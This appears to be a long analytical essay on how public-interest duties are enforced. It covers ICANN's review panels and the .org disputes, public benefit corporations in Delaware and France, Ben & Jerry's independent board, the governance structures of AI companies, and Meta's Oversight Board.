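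The next important panel was bolder, holding that its rulings would bind ICANN. It was hearing the case of DotConnectAfrica Trust (DCA Trust), which had applied to run .africa. In April 2015 the panel also set aside an ICANN bylaw that limited hearings to legal argument and required all evidence in writing. Domain Mondo's *IRP Panel in DCA Trust Case Overrules ICANN Bylaws Provision* (2015) quotes the panel's finding that the bylaw "unduly and improperly restricts" it. That July the panel ruled for DCA Trust. Three months later, however, a different panel decided that it could only recommend action to ICANN's board.

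In October 2016 the US government gave up its remaining oversight of the naming system, and ICANN adopted new bylaws to reassure people who wondered what would replace that oversight. Review panels had previously checked whether the board avoided conflicts of interest, gathered enough facts and used independent judgment. Under the new bylaws, they examine disputes *de novo*, or afresh, and review the actions of staff as well as directors. They must still respect the board's reasonable business judgment when a claim concerns its fiduciary duties of care and loyalty.

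The new bylaws also call the IRP a "final, binding arbitration process". But they keep the old distinction between declaring a breach and recommending a remedy, and they let the board "affirm or reject compliance" with a ruling if it gives public reasons.

### Price caps and the sale of .org

Until 2019, ICANN's contracts limited the operators of .org, .info and .biz to wholesale price increases of 10% a year. ICANN had proposed dropping these caps in 2005 but backed down when the public objected. In 2012 it opened applications for new domains, and more than 1,200 were eventually added, none with a cap. Dennis Carlton, an economist ICANN had hired, advised that caps on the new domains would do consumers little good, but he based this partly on the assumption that the older domains would keep theirs.

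When the three contracts expired in June 2019, ICANN's staff moved them to the standard contract for new domains, which has no price cap. The staff had first invited public comments. IP Twins (2020), a domain-name company, counted 3,252 comments against the change to .org and six in favour. People who buy domain names naturally dislike higher prices, and a comment period is not a referendum, but the staff went against the closest thing to a bottom-up process that this decision received.

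On 13 November the Internet Society, the nonprofit that owns PIR, announced that it was selling PIR to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm. The price was $1.13 billion (Murphy 2020, *As ICANN meets to decide .org's fate, California AG says billion-dollar deal*). PIR would become a for-profit company and take on a large loan to help pay for its own purchase. A new owner could now raise .org's prices without limit, at the expense of charities that could not easily move to another domain.

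Ethos tried to meet this objection by offering to write "public interest commitments" into the .org contract. Price rises would average no more than 10% a year for eight years from the start of the 2019 contract. A new stewardship council could veto changes to PIR's policies on censorship and on the use of registrants' data. The price limit would have been easy to check, but it would have expired in 2027. The council's value depended on who would choose its members and whether they would stand up to the owner.

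The sale needed ICANN's consent. ICANN answers both to its community and to California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state. In January 2020, ICANN (2020) announced that the attorney general's office had asked for information about the deal. On 15 April, in *Proposed Ethos Capital Takeover of .ORG Registry Agreement*, Attorney General Becerra (2020) urged ICANN to refuse consent.

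Becerra judged the sale by ICANN's own articles of incorporation. He wrote that ICANN had chosen PIR in 2002 because of its commitment to noncommercial users, and that PIR would lose that character under Ethos. After the sale, PIR would owe tax, a return to investors and a $300 million loan due in five years, none of which it owed as a nonprofit. Ethos had not identified the new services that were supposed to pay for this. If the plan failed, cuts could threaten the stability of a domain on which the Red Cross and the World Health Organization depend. The contract also contained a presumption of renewal, so nonprofits using the domain would have little protection against a bad operator. Becerra cited the ignored comments on price caps as a sign that ICANN was no longer responsive to its stakeholders, and warned that he would take "whatever action necessary".

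ICANN's board had planned to decide that week but agreed with the parties to extend the deadline to 4 May. On 30 April it refused consent. Its main reason was that .org would pass from an organisation with a public-interest mission to one bound to serve its investors. It also doubted that the stewardship council would be properly independent.

Becerra's letter added to concerns already raised by a coalition of 824 nonprofits, members of Congress and UN human rights experts, and ICANN had been asking PIR hard questions for months. But Domain Name Wire, a trade publication, observed that the attorney general, unlike the other opponents, "has teeth". Thousands of objections had failed to save the price caps a year earlier. This time the objectors included an official who could investigate ICANN and take it to court for departing from its charitable purposes, and he interpreted its public-interest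 duty as limiting what it could decide as well as how it made decisions.

### Namecheap's victory

In February 2020, Namecheap had filed an IRP against the removal of the price caps. ICANN first argued that Namecheap had no standing, because a registrar can pass higher prices on to its customers. The panel held that Namecheap did have standing, because it had a concrete interest in the procedures ICANN had allegedly skipped and a ten-year contract without caps exposed it to a real risk of price rises.

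The arbitrators held on 23 December 2022 that they would decide what the articles and bylaws meant, giving no weight to the board's reading. This standard is stricter than the one American courts apply to agencies under *Kisor*.

The arbitrators found that ICANN had acted secretly. Its staff had published a list of the public's comments without really answering them, and ICANN claimed legal privilege over nearly all its internal documents, so there was almost no record of why it thought the caps unnecessary. The arbitrators also found that the wrong people had taken the decision, because removing the caps was a matter of policy, which the board had to decide at a formal meeting after public notice. The board had instead discussed the caps at a private workshop in January 2019 and kept no minutes. Afterwards a staff member told the operator of .biz that he had received the "all clear". When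 Namecheap complained, ICANN said the board had made no decision.

Namecheap lost its claim that ICANN had discriminated by leaving caps on .com and .net, and a challenge over .biz came too late. The panel declared that ICANN had failed to follow the procedures for determining the global public interest, but did not decide whether removing the caps was against that interest. It also left open whether the clause imposes any "substantive" duty, which could forbid a decision even when ICANN had followed those procedures. Neither side had cited a ruling on that question, and the board would have to reconsider the caps anyway.

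The arbitrators then considered what they could make ICANN do. In one provision, ICANN consented to be bound by every ruling, but in another, its board kept the power to reject compliance. The arbitrators found the two provisions contradictory and applied the more specific one, the board's power to reject. They could therefore declare a breach but only recommend a remedy, and they made seven recommendations. Domain Name Wire (2023) reported that ICANN, in its first public response, took the position that it could decide what to do with the decision.

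The board accepted the panel's declarations in January 2023 and in June told its staff to hire an economist. ICANN (2024) answered the recommendations in a board paper for 10 November 2024, and the board resolved that day to leave .org and .info without price caps.

| What the panel recommended | What ICANN did |
|---|---|
| The board, not the staff, should decide how to respond | The board decided |
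| Consider an open process, with diverse stakeholders, on whether caps serve the global public interest | Published the economist's report and invited Namecheap to reply, but held no new public comment period |
| Consider an expert study of whether .org and .info have market power | Commissioned one |
| Seek caps if they prove to be in the public interest, and consider approaching the operators even before deciding | Decided against caps and treated the economist's report as a sufficient answer |
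| Consider clearer rules on which decisions belong to the board | Asked its chief executive to consider whether clearer rules would help |

The second row is the hardest to reconcile with the articles. The board did look again at the comments from 2019, but a question that was supposedly for the whole internet community to answer went to one economist and one complainant. The board paper classed the decision as an "Organizational Administrative function that does not require public comment".

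The economist, Gregory Leonard, concluded that neither domain had "substantial and durable market power". He noted that .org's price had not risen since 2019 and that .info's had risen no faster than the old cap allowed. He also pointed to growing competition from new domains and to a contract term that lets customers lock in the current price for up to ten years. Namecheap objected that he had not measured how readily customers would switch domains, and suspected that the operators were holding prices down until the dispute ended. Leonard replied that the data needed to measure switching did not exist.

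Later prices have not settled the argument. Murphy (2026), in *Namecheap abandons fight for .org price caps*, reports that PIR had still not raised .org's price, while .info had gone from $10.84 in 2019 to $19. The cap would have allowed $19.20 after six annual rises of 10%, so the for-profit company that runs .info has charged almost the maximum. US consumer prices rose by about a quarter over the same period, which makes competition look like a weak restraint. Leonard himself gave weight to PIR's status as a nonprofit that has promised not to raise .org prices unreasonably. PIR is still a nonprofit because ICANN refused the sale, and that refusal may have done more for .org users than Namecheap's victory did.

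Namecheap also sued in Los Angeles in early 2024, and in February 2025 a judge confirmed the panel's ruling. Two months later Namecheap (2025) asked the judge to enforce the recommendations, complaining that ICANN regarded itself as "judgment-proof". The judge declined that July. Murphy (2025) reports in *Namecheap loses attempt to bring back .org price caps* that the court found ICANN had considered the recommendations, so there was "nothing for this Court to enforce". Namecheap dropped a second IRP over the same contracts in November 2025, keeping the right to file again. After nearly six years, it had established that ICANN broke its own rules but had not got the price caps restored.

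### Slow and expensive

Under the bylaws, ICANN pays the arbitrators and the administrative fees, which came to about $856,000 in the first Namecheap case. But each side normally pays its own lawyers and experts, and Namecheap (2022) argued that proving economic harm to ICANN's standard could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, or even millions, before anyone considered the merits. A company that manages ten million domain names can consider spending that much, but most of the small charities that wrote in about .org can't afford to.

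The dispute over .web took even longer. In 2016 Verisign, which runs .com, secretly financed the winning $135 million bid for the domain at auction. The runner-up, Afilias, filed an IRP. In May 2021, Afilias (2021) announced that the arbitrators had unanimously found ICANN in breach for its handling of the company's complaints. They left ICANN to decide whether Verisign's arrangement had broken the auction rules, and further proceedings followed. According to Domain Incite's *web could be a huge payday for Verisign*, the parties finally settled on confidential terms, and .web went live in 2026, run by Verisign. Domain Incite suspects that Verisign paid its rival to withdraw. If so, the IRP gave the rival bargaining power, but the public learned little about whether the auction had been fair.

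ICANN could have made these cases quicker. For more than a decade its bylaws had called for a standing panel of trained arbitrators, three of whom would hear each case, but the board did not approve one until January 2024 and named its 12 members that September. A community group had chosen the candidates, which helps their independence, although ICANN excluded a thirteenth as ineligible without saying why. ICANN and community members discuss the detailed procedural rules together, but Domain Incite reports that the law firm Jones Day, which defends ICANN in IRP cases, writes the legal text.

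### The community's veto

If ICANN could rewrite its bylaws on its own, even a stronger panel would offer little protection. The 2016 reforms therefore gave new powers to the Empowered Community, a body through which ICANN's main constituencies act together. It can block changes to the most important bylaws, including those on the IRP, and can remove directors.

ICANN tested this veto in 2024. It had about $220 million from domain auctions for grants, and the community agreed that disappointed applicants should not be able to start an IRP, since the money would go to lawyers. But the board proposed an amendment that would also have let ICANN exempt other programmes from review in future. Trademark owners had already asked the board to reconsider its approach to the grants, but a board committee dismissed their request because they had not shown any specific harm to themselves. The trademark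 owners could not find another group with the money to join them. Almost every part of the community opposed the amendment, however, and one director, Becky Burr, acknowledged in May that it would not pass. By August the board had limited it to the grants.

The best evidence for ICANN's bottom-up model is probably that groups that disagree about most things defended the review process together, without having to prove an injury or pay for a lawsuit. But the veto covers ICANN's constitution, not the contracts it signs. To challenge a decision like the one on price caps, the community would need to bring its own IRP. On paper, that is a far stronger remedy than Namecheap's, because ICANN must pay both sides' costs and its board must comply within 30 days if it loses. But the conditions for starting one are demanding, and nobody had ever brought one when constituencies discussed the idea during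 the 2024 dispute.

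## Companies that write a public benefit into their charters

Unlike ICANN, a business that takes on a public-interest duty has shareholders, whose investments may suffer when the board puts the public first. Shareholders usually elect the directors and vote on the charter, so even directors who want to interpret the duty broadly may have to answer to owners who want it interpreted narrowly.

Delaware leaves oversight of a public benefit corporation's mission to its directors. France's *société à mission* adds oversight by a committee, an outside verifier and a court. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's went further in 2000, when it gave responsibility for its social mission to a board that its new owner was not supposed to be able to dismiss.

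| | Delaware public benefit corporation | French *société à mission* | Ben & Jerry's after 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the duty | the company | the company | Ben & Jerry's and its buyer, by contract |
| Who interprets it | the directors | management, then the verifier | the independent board |
| Who judges compliance | the directors | a mission committee and the verifier | the independent board, or a court if someone sues |
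| Who can change it | a majority of the shares | the shareholders | both parties, though the owner rewrote the board's bylaws in 2025 |
| Who can complain | shareholders above a set holding | a prosecutor or anyone with an interest | the independent directors, on some matters |
| What follows from a breach | a court order, rarely damages | loss of the label | a court order or damages |

### Delaware: directors who balance

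Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, introduced the public benefit corporation (PBC), a type of for-profit company, in 2013. Section 362 of the state's corporation law requires a PBC's charter to name at least one specific public benefit, which can be almost any good effect on people or communities other than the shareholders. The company must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the benefit named in its charter.

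The board of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter, but the law doesn't set how much weight each gets. Suppose a PBC has chosen affordable medicine as its benefit and can sell a drug at $20, $40 or $60 a dose. Each step up earns more for shareholders and prices out more patients. The board would have struck a balance whether it picked $20 or picked $60 and explained that the money would pay for research.

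Section 365 gives directors the duty to balance but protects them from most of its consequences. A director satisfies the duty with a decision that is informed, free of personal interest and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A Delaware court applying this test is more deferential than the reviewer in the invented example of "excessive harm", who rejected readings that the text did not allow.

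The patients who cannot afford the drug have no claim. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, quote the subsection under which a director owes no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit. Since 2020, a director's failure to balance the competing interests has also not in itself counted as bad faith or disloyalty, unless the charter provides otherwise. This matters because most charters excuse directors from paying damages for anything less serious than bad faith or disloyalty.

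Under section 366, the company must send its shareholders a statement at least every two years. It covers the objectives the board has set for the public benefit, the standards the board has chosen for measuring progress, the facts about that progress, and the board's own assessment of how well the company did. The company need not publish the statement or have an outsider check it, though its charter can require both.

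Under Section 367, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue over the balancing duty. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough, an amount a pension fund could hold. The threshold is hard to meet in a large private company. Anthropic, a PBC, raised money in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, so a 2% stake was worth $7.6 billion. By Fried and Reiter's estimate, each of its seven co-founders held slightly less than 2%, so apparently none of them could have sued alone.

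Shareholders who meet the threshold would still need a reason to sue when winning would lower profits. Some might have one, such as a foundation that invested because of the mission. But most people who own 2% of a company hope to make money from it, and the people who would gain from a lawsuit cannot bring one. No court appears to have held a PBC or its directors liable for neglecting the benefit in the charter. PBCs may all be keeping their promises, but so few people can sue that the record would probably look much the same if they were not.

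The form's main legal effect is to let directors pursue ends other than profit. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company are supposed to run it for its shareholders' benefit, and a shareholder can object if they knowingly give up profit for some other end. Directors of a public benefit corporation can answer that the charter requires them to weigh other interests. This protects a board that wants to serve the public, but it does little to make an unwilling board do so. Shareholders can also remove the public benefit from the charter. This required two-thirds of the shares until 2020 and now requires only a majority.

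Other American states require more of their versions, usually called benefit corporations. Most require an annual report that assesses the company against a third party's standard, and most require the company to post it on its website. In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), the legal scholar J. Haskell Murray looked for these reports from a sample of roughly a hundred benefit corporations and found that fewer than one in ten had complied. Many companies in such an early sample were small and new, and some owners may not have known about the requirement. A company can also do good without reporting it. The result is not direct evidence about Delaware, whose PBCs report privately to their shareholders.

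A missing benefit report was about as easy to spot as a missing half-hour of children's television. But the benefit corporations didn't need anyone's approval to keep operating, whereas television stations needed the FCC to renew their licences.

### France: a committee, a verifier and a judge

France created the *société à mission*, or company with a mission, in the PACTE law of May 2019, a broad statute on business growth. A company that wants the label writes a purpose into its articles, along with social and environmental objectives of its own choosing.

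That freedom lets a company build its mission around what it already sells. ChannelNews' *Oodrive est désormais une société à mission* reports that Oodrive, a French maker of collaboration software, adopted three objectives in 2026. They are to keep its customers' sensitive data secure and confidential, to promote Europe's digital independence from extraterritorial foreign laws, and to combine data protection with environmental restraint, ethics and inclusion. These may be worthy aims, but a European company that sells secure software would have good commercial reasons to pursue at least the first two without any mission.

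French law requires stricter checks. A mission committee, separate from the board and including at least one employee, monitors the company's progress. The committee can demand documents, and it reports to the shareholders every year. Companies with fewer than 50 employees may appoint a single person instead. An independent verifier then examines, normally every two years, whether the company has met its objectives, and the company must publish the verifier's opinion. If the opinion is negative, or the company has not met one of the legal conditions, a public prosecutor or anyone with an interest can ask a court to order the company to stop using the label. *Le premier baromètre des sociétés à mission*, an early survey of these companies by the Observatoire des sociétés à mission, describes the status as revocable for this reason.

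This gives directors less control than Delaware does, because an outside verifier judges compliance and people who own no shares can complain. But unless the articles provide otherwise, the company's management chooses the verifier, as companies choose their financial auditors, and a verifier who wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient. The verifier also judges the company against objectives the company wrote, so a company that promises little can pass easily.

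The accounting firm KPMG (2023) studied 50 of these companies and found that 56% of the reports did not include the verifier's opinion, although publication is compulsory. Nearly all had appointed a mission committee, even small companies that did not have to. The companies were therefore much more reliable about the part of the system they ran themselves than about the part that might embarrass them. Outsiders who cannot read the opinion cannot tell whether there are grounds to go to court. No prominent company seems to have lost the label.

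About 2,600 companies now have the status, according to Mediatico's *Sociétés à mission* (2026). On 3 November 2026, their association published a study of its effects, carried out with KPMG and the engineering school Mines Paris-PSL. The headline of Carenews' *Sociétés à mission* (2026) summarised the findings as showing that the status speeds up projects but has little impact on performance. The association has an interest in finding good news, so the second finding is more believable than the first.

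Danone, the yoghurt and bottled-water group, was an early case in which the status did not protect a chief executive from dissatisfied investors. In June 2020 it became the first large listed company to adopt the status, with more than 99% of the votes in favour. Its chief executive, Emmanuel Faber, told shareholders that they had toppled a statue of Milton Friedman, the economist who argued that a company's social responsibility is to increase its profits. Nine months later the board removed Faber, after two investment funds, Bluebell Capital and Artisan Partners, had campaigned for new leadership because Danone's returns lagged behind its rivals'.

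Removing Faber broke none of Danone's commitments, and the company kept its label, objectives and mission committee. The mission outlasted the man who had promoted it, which could be considered a success. But the committee had no say in who ran the company, and the next chief executive knew why Faber had lost the job.

In *Public Benefit and Private Profit*, a sceptical essay about such companies, Jones describes their investors as agreeing to give up some profit as long as the company's survival is not at stake. Danone was profitable and in no danger of failing when Faber left, so its investors were less patient than those Jones describes.

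### Ben & Jerry's: a board the owner could not dismiss

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and made it known for supporting left-wing causes. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and in 2000 the consumer-goods company Unilever bought it. To get the deal, Unilever accepted an arrangement that van den Hoek (2025) calls unique.

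Fried and Reiter describe an eleven-seat board at Ben & Jerry's. Unilever filled two seats, including one for the chief executive, whom it also appointed. The other nine belonged to independent directors, who chose their own successors and could be removed only by a majority of their own group. Unilever controlled finance and operations. The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and for the essential integrity of its brand, and could block any use of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity. It also directed the company's charitable giving, most of which went to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation.

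The board and Unilever kept their disagreements private for two decades. The board released flavours supporting progressive causes. It says it also persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, by arguing that this would betray the social mission.

In July 2021 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, decided to end sales in Israeli-occupied territory. Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added a line saying that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The board told NBC News that it had not agreed to this and accused Unilever of violating the acquisition agreement.

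Whether the board had the power to do this depended on what the social mission was. Fried and Reiter think it lacked that power. The agreement let the mission evolve only in ways consistent with its history, which they identify with priorities such as sustainable farming, philanthropy and opposition to growth hormones in milk. The charter also describes the mission as "nonpartisan", and a boycott connected with Israel was clearly partisan. Yet the same passage of the charter includes the aim to "eliminate injustices in our local, national and international communities", which gives the board's reading some support. On questions about the trademark, the agreement required only that the board's judgment be reasonable.

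No court clearly resolved the dispute, because Unilever sold the business in question. At least half a dozen American states had ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and the licensee had sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by permanently transferring the Israeli business to him, including the rights to the Hebrew and Arabic names. The board could veto uses of the trademark, but Unilever controlled the company's dealings and so could make the sale.

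The board sued. Under a settlement that December, later amended, Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million for human rights groups and $2 million a year to support Palestinian almond farmers. The two sides then disagreed about which groups should get the money. An arbitrator decided in March 2024 that Unilever had reasonably rejected Mittal's first choices. In November 2024 the board sued again, this time also alleging that Unilever had censored its statements about Gaza.

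### The owner rewrites the rules

In 2025 Unilever began to dismantle the arrangement. Ben & Jerry's chief executive left that year. The company's independent directors say Unilever forced the departure because the chief executive supported the company's activism, while Unilever calls it a resignation. In June Unilever stopped funding the foundation, complaining that the foundation's trustees would not cooperate with an audit. Greenfield resigned in September after 47 years. In December Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company.

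Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws at about the same time. It limited directors to nine years, counting years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. It also required the remaining directors to sign Magnum's code of conduct, and three resigned instead. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports that six of the eight directors left. The two who remained were the company's own appointees.

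Term limits and codes of conduct are ordinary good practice, and Magnum says its changes were only that. But a term limit that counts past service, adopted during a lawsuit brought by the directors it removes, is also a way to dismiss directors whom the owner had promised not to dismiss. Magnum changed who was eligible to interpret the social mission without having to change its text.

In March 2026 the foundation won permission to join the lawsuit, Marrow reports in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. But on 21 August Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), he held that the "plain meaning" of the merger agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the foundation a right to sue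 on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They could still challenge the new eligibility rules, and claims over the missed settlement payments went ahead.

The lawyers who drafted the 2000 agreement set out the board's powers in detail and provided that Ben & Jerry's could get an injunction against a breach. But as Castel read it, they did not give the independent directors the right to seek one in the company's name.

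Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. In *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), Cohen said the company had appointed them improperly, while a spokeswoman said the appointments gave it the governance the merger agreement requires. In September Magnum filed counterclaims accusing Mittal of breaching her fiduciary duties. Among other things, it alleges that she steered about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyers call the allegations slander and say Magnum is punishing her for defending Palestinian rights.

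Cohen and Greenfield have since explored buying out the company and giving its employees shares. Magnum replied that Ben & Jerry's "is not for sale", according to Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum*.

### Too much power or too little?

Fried and Reiter think the trouble lay in the design. A company that wants to serve society may entrust its mission to guardians whom investors cannot dismiss. But serving society is too open-ended a goal for anyone to pay guardians by results, and guardians who choose their own successors answer to no one. Most critics expect the guardians to do too little because the company needs its investors' money, but Fried and Reiter warn that they may do too much and hurt both the investors and the mission.

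Fried and Reiter see this "double trouble" at Ben & Jerry's, whose directors campaigned to get its ice cream out of the occupied territories. Unilever faced lawsuits, divestment and a hostile press, and the campaign left the Israeli licensee owning the business there in perpetuity. Fried and Reiter find the same pattern at OpenAI, where the nonprofit board tried to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and lost most of its own members instead. They know of only one other company with such guardians, Anthropic, which lets a large enough majority of shareholders override the trust that appoints most of its directors. They call this override a "kill switch" and think it lowers the risk.

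This argument is partly persuasive. Good intentions do not give a director good judgment, and people who cannot lose their seats have less reason to notice that a plan is failing. Mittal's board seems to have announced a boycott without working out how Unilever could respond. If Magnum's allegations about the foundation's money are true, they would illustrate a more familiar problem with people who answer to nobody.

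The evidence of harm to investors is weaker than it appears. Fried and Reiter write that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement, but they acknowledge that it published disappointing results in the same few days. The news report they cite for the fall attributes it in the headline to rising commodity prices. They also mention that Unilever's chief executive later left, but the headline they cite for his departure links it to a failed bid for part of the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor. The boycott surely cost Unilever something, but nobody has separated that cost from the rest. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes.

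The harm to the mission has another possible explanation. The directors failed because Unilever had kept the power to sell the Israeli business, and they lost their seats because Magnum could rewrite the bylaws. Guardians with a veto over such sales, and over changes to the rules on their membership, might have got what they wanted. That outcome would have been worse for Unilever, and perhaps for anyone who thought the boycott wrong, but it would not have defeated the mission as the directors understood it. Fried and Reiter reply that everyone treated the directors as unremovable for more than four years, and that the legality of the removals is still disputed. Their reply is stronger on the loss of seats than on the sale.

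The arrangement failed at two of the three companies, but at one of them it had first worked tolerably for twenty years. Fried and Reiter accept that guardians might work well elsewhere, even indefinitely.

Tallarita, a legal scholar who wrote about OpenAI in 2024, agrees that protecting a board from investors is not enough, because somebody must still keep the board to its mission. A kill switch makes guardians answer to the people whose pressure they are there to resist, and Fried and Reiter concede that it also leaves the guardians less able to protect the public. Tallarita would instead give outsiders the power to enforce the mission and a strong incentive to use it, much as companies already use money to align outsiders with their commercial goals. He admits that the problem may be insoluble. None of the three designs is close to his proposal. France lets outsiders complain but doesn't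 reward them for it, and Delaware gives them no role in enforcement.

### Three AI companies compared

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, November 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, examines whether corporate structure makes a difference at the companies building the most advanced AI. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is a conventional for-profit corporation. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, added a business with capped profits and now runs that business as a public benefit corporation (PBC). Anthropic combines a PBC with a trust. All three say in nearly the same words that they work for humanity's benefit, which makes them easy to compare.

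Lévesque sets out the legal structures, examines what the companies did under them, and considers how anyone might enforce the missions. Because OpenAI changed its form twice, she compares structures over time as well as between companies. She finds that the outcomes converge despite the different structures. All three companies "move to the beat of the market" and choose money over the mission when the two conflict.

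Her explanation is that advanced AI costs so much that developers have to keep raising funds. Anthropic, for instance, reported an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The explanation fits the two younger companies better than Alphabet, which can pay for much of its AI work out of advertising profits. If Alphabet also favours financial interests, dependence on new investors cannot be the whole cause. Having ordinary shareholders who expect a return may be enough to make a company favour those interests.

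Three companies are too few to show whether structure matters. They compete in one industry for the same engineers and customers, so they may behave similarly because of the industry rather than because their charters share a weakness. The public record is also lopsided, because a product launched too early makes news, while a board's decision to turn down a profitable product may never become public. It is often unclear whether a company acted for the public benefit or for profit, since a company that sells AI to banks and hospitals has commercial reasons to make it safe.

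Even so, Lévesque's finding is what the law would suggest. PBC status allows directors to put the public first but almost never forces them to. Ben & Jerry's is a partial exception, because in July 2021 its structure led it to choose its mission over the financial interest of its owner, Unilever. Unilever took eleven months to undo that decision, and the directors who made it kept their power for more than four years.

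## Meta's Oversight Board

Ben & Jerry's independent directors sat on the board of the company whose mission they interpreted. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, instead gave the job of interpretation to an Oversight Board outside the company. The Board can overrule Meta on whether a post stays up, and Meta has promised to obey its decisions.

The duty in this case is Meta's promise to its users. Its Community Standards, the rules on what people may post, aim to protect free expression without sacrificing safety, privacy and dignity. For years Meta's own staff wrote these rules, interpreted them and heard every appeal. In 2018 the company, then called Facebook, faced criticism over the misuse of personal data and over hate speech during the persecution of the Rohingya in Myanmar. That year it announced that outsiders would decide some of the hardest cases. No other platform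 has done the same, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's review of its first five years.

### How the board works

Under the charter of the Oversight Board (2023), Meta funds the board through a trust, appoints the trustees, and cannot take back money it has already given. The trust owns a company that employs the board's staff and pays its members, whose pay may not depend on how they rule.

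Meta picked the first co-chairs, and together they chose the other original members. Since then a committee of the board has selected new members, and the trustees formally appoint them. Members serve at most three terms of three years. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a ruling. Meta would find it harder than Magnum did to remove members by rewriting the rules, because Meta, most of the trustees and most of the board must all agree to any change to the charter.

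A user who has lost an appeal inside Meta has 15 days to appeal to the board, and Meta can refer cases too. The board chooses which cases to hear. Five members decide each standard case, including at least one from the region concerned. If they order Meta to restore or remove a post, it must do so within seven days unless that would break the law. Meta must also look for identical posts in a similar context, but it acts on them only if it decides it has the technical capacity.

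Under the June 2025 bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), the board cannot review private messages, WhatsApp or Marketplace listings unless Meta decides otherwise. Meta may also withhold information from the board that it considers unnecessary for a decision or thinks it should not share for reasons such as privacy or safety.

The board's rulings on posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations do not. Meta only has to respond to the recommendations publicly within 60 days. In an early case, Instagram's software had removed a post about the symptoms of breast cancer. The board could order Meta to restore the post, but it could only advise Meta to fix the software so that it wouldn't remove similar posts. Meta did introduce a new tool, which over 28 days in 2023 sent about 1,000 more posts on breast cancer to human reviewers instead of simply removing them.

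The charter also limits the standards the board can apply to Meta. The board judges whether a decision was consistent with Meta's own policies and values, and the charter mentions human rights norms only in connection with removing content. The board has gone further and applied human rights law to harmful posts that Meta left up. But Meta can change the Community Standards whenever it likes, whereas ICANN cannot alone rewrite the founding documents that its review panels apply.

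### The suspension of Donald Trump

On 7 January 2021, the day after a crowd of President Donald Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol, Facebook suspended him indefinitely. It then asked the board to review the suspension.

The board ruled on 5 May. It agreed that Trump's posts had seriously broken the rules and that Facebook was right to restrict him. But Facebook's rules provided for removing a post, suspending an account for a fixed time or disabling it permanently, not for suspending it indefinitely. The Oversight Board's *Case decision 2021-001-FB-FBR* (2021) called the indefinite suspension an "indeterminate and standardless" penalty. In its press release, the Oversight Board (2021) objected that this gave Facebook "total discretion" over when to lift the suspension. The board gave Facebook six months to choose a penalty consistent with the rules it applied to everyone else.

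Clegg (2021) welcomed the ruling on the company's behalf in *Oversight Board Upholds Facebook’s Decision to Suspend Donald Trump’s Accounts*, but pointed out that the board had not said how long the penalty should last. This understandably frustrated Facebook, which had hoped to hand over an awkward decision and got it back. But if the board had picked a number of years, it would have been writing a rule rather than applying one. In June Facebook settled on two years and published a scale of penalties for public figures during unrest, and it restored Trump's accounts in early 2023. The ruling had made the company write down a limit that it could otherwise have improvised. Meta also adopted a crisis protocol in August 2022 on the board's recommendation.

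### Who did the counting

People sent the board 558,235 appeals in 2024, and it issued 65 decisions, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). That is about one decision for every 8,600 appeals. The board had issued more than 200 decisions in its first five years, according to *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*, published by the technology newsletter Platformer.

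The share of cases in which the board overturns Meta is less informative than it sounds. Of the 65 decisions in 2024, 31 were summary decisions, which the board issues when Meta has already admitted its mistake, and those alone put the share at nearly half. The board also picks its cases for their importance, so they can't show how often Meta gets ordinary posts wrong. Appeals Centre Europe, which hears disputes with social media platforms under EU law, decides many more cases. Its *Transparency Report* (2025) records over 1,500 decisions by the end of August 2025, more than three-quarters of them against the platform. But users who complain are not a random sample either, and EU law does not make the centre's decisions binding.

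How successful the board's recommendations have been depends on how one measures success. In its five-year review, the board wrote that Meta "has implemented 75%" of more than 300 recommendations, but the board's figures from August 2025 are less favorable.

| What had happened to the recommendation | Number |
|---|---|
| Published evidence showed that Meta had carried it out | 60 |
| Published evidence showed that Meta had carried out part of it | 47 |
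| Meta reported progress | 89 |
| Meta said it had done it, or already did it, but published no proof | 47 |
| Meta declined, in 12 cases after studying whether it was feasible | 46 |
| Meta omitted or reframed it | 26 |

The board could confirm that Meta had fully carried out fewer than one in five of its recommendations, and at least partly carried out about one in three. The share reaches three-quarters only if unfinished work and unproven claims are included. Meta keeps its own tally, and *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) reports that the company had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. Of those it was still tracking in the second half of that year, Meta marked 21 as complete and 66 as in progress or long term.

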